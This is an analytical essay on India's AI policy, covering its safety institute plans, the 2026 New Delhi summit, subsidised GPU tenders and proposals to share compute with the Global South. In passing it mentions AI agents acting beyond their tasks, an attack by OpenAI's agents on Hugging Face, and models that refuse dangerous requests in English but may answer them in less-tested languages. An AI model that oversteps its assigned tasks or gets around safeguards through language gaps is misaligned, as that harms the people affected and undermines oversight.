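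A better argument, I think, is that nobody abroad has the same reason to check how a model handles caste, or whether a voice-cloning detector works in Tamil. Britain and the leading companies already test for biological and cyber risks, and an Indian institute with 2.4 million dollars would add little by repeating their tests. In Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026), Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat argued that an Indian industry commitment should ensure that AI works reliably in local languages and does not exploit users' lack of knowledge about it.

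That justifies starting with Indian harms, but it does not show that India can leave frontier risk to others. Many Indian applications run on foreign models, which could hurt Indians whether or not India pauses its own research. The ministry partly accepts this. The same sources said that AI agents acting beyond their tasks already fall under the duty to report cyber incidents, and that the government was tightening the reporting rules. Reporting helps after something has gone wrong, but it does not help the government learn beforehand what a new model can do.

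Srikanth Velamakanni, the chairman of Nasscom, India's main software industry body, wanted binding rules, even though Singh had defended light regulation largely for industry's sake. Velamakanni said safety "must stay ahead of capability to prevent catastrophic risks" and called voluntary measures necessary but "woefully insufficient". He pointed to medicines and aviation, where competent regulators had improved safety without stopping innovation. He supported binding rules but wanted to be sure that Indians would not lose access to frontier models because of them.

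A permanent team of ten or so specialists would cost less than copying the British institute. It could study other institutes' results, question the companies, and repeat the most important tests in Indian languages. Those tests would serve both agendas, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may well answer it in a language its developers tested less. This would still require hiring staff and getting access to the models.

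### Safety at the New Delhi summit

The same division appeared at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Vaishnaw unveiled the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments there, and thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed them. Nidhi Singh and colleagues explain that the companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems and to improve their testing across underrepresented languages and cultures.

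Neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which held three events on frontier safety during the summit, welcomed the commitments but said they did not address "how safety decisions are actually made at the frontier". He said they also left out how companies assess risks before deployment and who answers for failures, according to Lokmat Times' *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* (2026). He describes the text correctly. In the companies' defence, sixteen developers had already signed frontier safety commitments at Seoul, and a summit about AI's benefits could reasonably cover other ground. But each summit can reason the same way about the last one, and someone needs to keep asking about voluntary promises.

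Earlier that week, Hodes had complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of these meetings, Asianet Newsable reported. At the same event, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks within years. The Carnegie India essays show a similar decline in the meetings' declarations. "Safety" appears fifteen times in Bletchley's, fourteen in Seoul's, six in Paris's and not at all in New Delhi's, which uses the phrase "secure and trusted" AI.

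Counting words is weak evidence, however. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes by then, but Britain's kept testing for severe risks. The summit also had a working group on safe and trusted AI, which proposed an AI Safety Commons, also called the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in developing countries. That would extend Singh's idea of tools for developers beyond India, but it has the same limitation. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), a government note on one of the summit's sessions, acknowledges that frontier capabilities are advancing faster than the institutions that should govern them.

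### October 2026

By October, the mission's leaders were talking about frontier risk directly. At the India Mobile Congress in New Delhi, Shrivastava said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The American and Chinese presidents had recently agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Shrivastava objected to the two countries settling safety rules between themselves and wanted India and others to take part.

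His examples would not have fit in Singh's list of bias, privacy and auditing tools, largely because the Hugging Face attack happened after Singh had left. The demand for a say would be more persuasive if India had test results to contribute.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, made a similar complaint at the same event. He said India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, used to compare models. India does have a voluntary TEC standard for assessing fairness, but it sets out a procedure of risk assessment, thresholds and bias testing, and testers still need suitable questions to put to the model. Vatsa's institute runs two of the thirteen projects. The study of gender bias in farming models is probably the project most likely to address his complaint, if its teams publish the data they have promised.

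## Sharing AI resources with the Global South

Singh wanted countries to share AI resources as well as safety tools. Shortly before the AI Impact Summit, he told Voice&Data, an Indian technology magazine, that India would present a model that "democratises access to datasets, democratises access to algorithms, democratises access to compute".

Singh modelled this on India's digital public infrastructure, in which India built shared systems for identity (Aadhaar), payments (UPI) and documents (DigiLocker), and other organisations built applications on top of them. For AI, the shared resources were compute, datasets and foundation models. India's versions of these were subsidised GPUs, the AIKosh platform with more than 7,000 datasets, and a set of Indian models that he said would be open source. He also wanted an "orchestration layer", something like a UPI for AI, so that someone building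 a health application could use all of these without choosing the chips, data and model separately.

The comparison suits datasets and models, which people can copy for almost nothing, but it suits compute less well. One more UPI payment doesn't delay anyone else's, but a GPU that is training one startup's model can't train another's at the same time, so somebody has to ration the GPU hours and pay for them.

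### Startups, other countries and sovereignty

Singh used the language of democratisation for several aims. Sometimes he meant cheap compute for Indian startups and researchers. "Compute should not be a problem that everybody solves," he said on a Davos edition of the podcast *Regulating AI* in January 2026, according to The American Bazaar. At other times he meant that developing countries in general should have these resources. He also wanted India to control the models it relied on, usually called "sovereign AI".

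Singh tended to treat offering other countries a template as the same as giving them access. In South Asian Herald's *In Conversation with Rajesh Mehta* (2026), he said that India's "sovereign AI stack" of subsidised compute, open models and datasets was "creating a template for nations to become creators of AI". But this template does not give other countries access to the mission's GPUs, which go to "Indian start-ups and academia", according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. A startup in Nairobi gets an example that its own government may not be able to afford to copy.

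Concern for sovereignty also makes sharing harder. Every GPU-hour India gives to foreigners is one that Indians can't use, and other governments can apply India's argument for sovereignty to India itself. Singh said at Davos that countries could not risk depending completely on foreign systems while geopolitical trust was declining. A Kenyan ministry that ran its services on Indian machines would depend on India in much the same way that he did not want India to depend on the United States.

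Open models remove much of this conflict. If Kenya downloads an Indian model and runs it on its own computers, India can still use the model as before and cannot switch off Kenya's copy. But India gives up control over who uses the model, which is a problem for the strategic and sensitive uses that Singh gave as a reason for sovereign models. Sharing a model rules out exclusive control but not the ability to run it at home, a distinction Singh doesn't seem to have drawn.

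Countries can share a method for collecting language data more easily than the data itself. In Swissnex's *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland* (March 2026), Singh noted that English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles and Hindi Wikipedia at most 200,000. The Bhashini translation programme had therefore asked native speakers to contribute recordings and text. Kenya could run the same kind of campaign, even though Hindi recordings are no use to a Swahili speech model.

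### Private chips at public prices

IndiaAI opened its compute tender in August 2024. Private companies buy the GPUs and put them in their own data centres. They quote an hourly price for each type of chip, and the other bidders have to match the lowest bid, according to NeGD (2025), the e-governance division. In later rounds, suppliers must match or undercut the existing rates. The government pays 40% of the bill for eligible users, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025).

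The government benefits because it pays when someone uses a chip and doesn't end up owning obsolete hardware. But where companies don't compete, even the lowest bid can be high. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) lists March 2026 prices of Rs 3,176 an hour for eight Nvidia A100 chips with the smaller memory and Rs 1,224 for eight of the newer, faster H100s. The older chips probably cost more because hardly any companies bid to supply them.

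Officials' GPU totals measure different things. In the first round, ten qualified bidders offered 18,693 GPUs against a target of 10,000, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a parliamentary reply from February. On 30 May, Vaishnaw added 15,916 to the 18,417 approved by then, for a total of 34,333, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. The figure was 38,231 on 25 March 2026, a few days before Singh's transfer (IANS, 2026).

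Suppliers have signed up to provide these GPUs, but by mid-June 2025 they had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. That was roughly half of the total announced two weeks earlier.

At the summit, Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). The government also set a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. An undated table from IndiaAI lists 45,081 chips, and a search found no higher official count.

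### What Rs 65 an hour buys

Singh told Voice&Data that a GPU cost about Rs 65 an hour in India, against a world price of $2 to $3. At the Indian price, a startup renting 64 GPUs for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours, would pay about Rs 30 lakh (3 million rupees). That is roughly $32,000 at Rs 93 to the dollar, the rate implied by a conversion that Nidhi Singh and colleagues made in April 2026. At $2 to $3 an hour, the same work would cost between $92,000 and $138,000.

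The comparison makes the scheme look better than it is, because Rs 65 is an average over all the chips, including small ones that nobody would choose for training a large model, and is almost certainly the price after the subsidy. IndiaAI's list price works out at Rs 153 an hour for each H100, a chip widely used to train foundation models. Taking off 40% leaves Rs 92, which is the H100 price Vaishnaw gave Parliament in July 2025, alongside the average of Rs 65, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*.

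A startup that wanted 64 H100s for a month would pay about Rs 42 lakh ($46,000), and the government would pay another Rs 28 lakh ($30,000). The full price is about $1.65 per GPU-hour, which is still 18% to 45% below the world price Singh gave, if he had H100s in mind. The tender did make compute cheaper, but taxpayers fund between a third and two-thirds of the startup's saving.

The official discounts are less reliable. MeitY told Parliament that the bids averaged 42% below market prices. But the Press Information Bureau's annex of bids lists the "market price" of one type of H100 as Rs 480 an hour when rented singly and Rs 1,401 an hour per GPU when rented in groups of eight, so a discount from the higher price doesn't mean much.

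It is also unclear how much of the pool is in use. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to startups and small firms, and 27 to academics and researchers. By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A pool of 38,000 GPUs running continuously would supply that many hours in about ten days. This doesn't necessarily mean that most of the pool is idle, because the count may leave out the chips set aside for teams building foundation models, and the suppliers have other customers. Still, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that suppliers would probably look for customers abroad. Either weak demand at home or better prices elsewhere would explain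 that.

### Reaching 500 million people

Singh called models, chips and datasets "means to an end", and said that the mission would succeed if most Indians used AI services, especially people now outside the digital economy. By his figures, about 900 million Indians use the internet and around 500 million do not use online services "meaningfully". He expected voice services in local languages to bring in a large share of them. He wanted to roll applications out to the whole population because, in his experience, pilot projects often don't expand beyond the pilot stage.

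This is a better test than counting GPUs, since a country can fill data centres without helping anyone, but "meaningfully" needs a definition. Including people who ring a crop line once a year, for example, would change the total by tens of millions. Voice helps people who can't read or type, but the barriers Singh listed at Davos also included lack of smartphones and connectivity. The toll-free number he described to TIME would work without a smartphone, though callers would still need a signal.

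A rough estimate supports Singh's view that running AI services across the country would take far more capacity than India had. IndiaAI's guide suggests four A100 chips for speech recognition with 90 people talking at once. At that rate, all 38,000 GPUs in the present pool, doing nothing else, could process speech from about 855,000 people at once. If 500 million people each used a service for five minutes a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, about 1.7 million would be talking at any moment. Real use would be concentrated in the daytime, and the service would also have to generate an answer and convert it to speech. On the other hand, newer chips are faster and software keeps improving.

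### The argument abroad

During the French summit, a conference at the École normale supérieure in Paris listed Singh in its programme for a session on 11 February 2025 called "Data for Development: Building AI in the Global South". A search found no record of what he said there or of any remarks by him at a United Nations meeting.

Singh's emphasis shifted a little with the audience. At Davos he talked about resilience and the risk of relying on foreign models, but he talked mostly about partnership when speaking to Swissnex, the Swiss network for research and innovation abroad. He said he did not see AI as a race, though he thought India could catch up with the best in the world. He also reported, without naming any, that many countries at the summit were interested in copying India's way of financing compute.

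### What the summit produced

Singh told Swissnex that 92 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Official counts vary. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February, and Vikaspedia, a government information site, later gave 91. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Nidhi Singh and colleagues count 92 countries plus the same two organisations. Governments probably kept joining after the summit, in which case Abhishek Singh's number was right by March.

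Attendance figures differ much more. Singh said over 500,000 people took part, while *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026) gives about 300,000 and the Carnegie India essays give about 600,000. Some of these figures may count entries rather than people.

Nothing in the declaration is binding. On sharing resources, the signatories "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the declaration describes as voluntary and non-binding. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter.

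The weak wording helps explain why so many signed. Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, and the American delegation in New Delhi still objected strongly to any global governance of AI. Singh could fairly call the breadth of support a major achievement in the geopolitics of 2026, though the signatories had agreed to very little.

The Global AI Impact Platform, which the declaration calls the Global AI Impact Commons, is a public collection of AI projects already in use, with notes on results, costs and what another country would need to repeat them. This kind of sharing costs India almost nothing. Singh said in March that the platform was live, with more than 80 cases from 30 countries. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courts. Its makers are now piloting it in Africa, where some countries share India's common law tradition.

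Carnegie India, which helped build the collection, warned that it needed a permanent home and stable funding to stay reliable, and suggested adding failed projects. Including them would improve the collection, because a ministry deciding what to buy can learn as much from an abandoned crop-advice tool as from a successful one.

Most of the money announced at the summit was private and meant for India. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani Enterprises $100 billion by 2035, mainly for data centres. Britain, by contrast, was to announce three projects for poorer countries under a £100 million programme, including support for AI in 40 African languages, according to Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins*.

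### A shared compute platform without computers

MAITRI (Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure) is the proposal closest to Singh's promise to other countries. Saurabh Garg, the secretary of India's statistics ministry, co-chaired the working group behind it with Kenya and Egypt. He described a voluntary platform through which countries could share compute, data and models, using only the parts they wanted, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). The declaration does not mention MAITRI.

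The need may be smaller than the rhetoric suggests. At the same session, the African technology entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau put Africa's requirement at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, of which the continent had about 5%. About 285 GPUs running all year would meet the full requirement. That is less than 1% of India's pool, and at the world price Singh gave, it would cost $5 million to $7.5 million. Her estimate presumably covers people ready to use the chips now, and demand would grow once they had them. But at that size, a shortage of hardware is less of an obstacle than the fact that no one has agreed to pay for the hours and decide who gets them.

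Distance is another difficulty. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance said that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds made it impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia to share compute. Such delays matter for a live conversation but very little for training a model, which runs for days on its own. Laws that keep data inside a country are a harder problem, because a hospital may not be allowed to send its records to Mumbai however good the connection is. Seow suggested that buyers pool their demand to bargain for lower prices, which doesn't require sharing machines.

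Martin Tisné, who heads the public-interest AI initiative Current AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand idle because nobody has the data, models or skills to use them. India's scheme partly guards against this by subsidising use instead of construction. A country with few private data centres couldn't simply copy it because no one would bid.

Singh acknowledged in March that shared global compute still needed money and cooperation from bodies such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. He hoped for a framework by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Garg said in May that the real work was only beginning, on the Carnegie India podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Nidhi Singh and Garg, 2026). By early December 2026, a search had found no budget, operator or hardware for MAITRI.

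India was still promoting the idea in other ways. In October it joined nine other pilot countries in a programme of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and offered its shared-compute model as an example, according to Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). The Geneva meeting has not taken place yet, so Singh's deadline has not passed.

### Dependence, scale and spectacle

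Nvidia made 82% of the chips in IndiaAI's table. Singh conceded that the company controlled much of the market, but pointed out that no single company or country controls the whole supply chain, since Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its designs and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. That is true but not very reassuring, because a buyer at the end of the chain is exposed to problems at every link. The other chips in the table come from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, which are all American, so more variety would protect India from a shortage at Nvidia but not from US export restrictions. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a supercomputer that the Emirati company G42 agreed to install in India. It would leave India exposed to the same restrictions, because its chips come from Cerebras, another American firm.

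Nachiappan argues in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* that "sovereign AI" may in practice mean interdependence. India seems to have accepted this, since it joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, on the margins of the summit. The scheme would still offer some protection against an export ban, because chips already running in Indian data centres would keep working and India would have a few years before they became outdated.

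India's public spending on compute is also tiny compared with private investment. The mission's compute budget is about half a billion dollars over five years, while American companies spent around $400 billion on AI data centres in 2025 alone. The pool is divided among 14 suppliers, so nobody could use all of it for one training run. This is too little compute to compete at the frontier, but enough to train useful models. Sarvam AI launched a model with 105 billion parameters at the summit, and Singh said Sarvam's models beat OpenAI's and Google's on certain multilingual benchmarks.

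Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the summit "should be mostly understood as spectacle". The non-binding declaration and the unfunded compute platform support his view, though the collection of working projects is at least a small exception. In a joint report with the Centre for the Study of Organised Hate, his group also described how AI was already enabling surveillance of and discrimination against Indian minorities, which may be the more serious complaint.

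Speech technology is central to Singh's plan for inclusion, but governments can also use it for surveillance. In January 2026 the chief minister of Maharashtra announced a tool meant to identify suspected Bangladeshis and Rohingya refugees by their language and speech patterns. A Bengali-speaking farmer has good reason to hesitate before calling a government voice service if another part of the state might use his accent to flag him as a suspected Bangladeshi.
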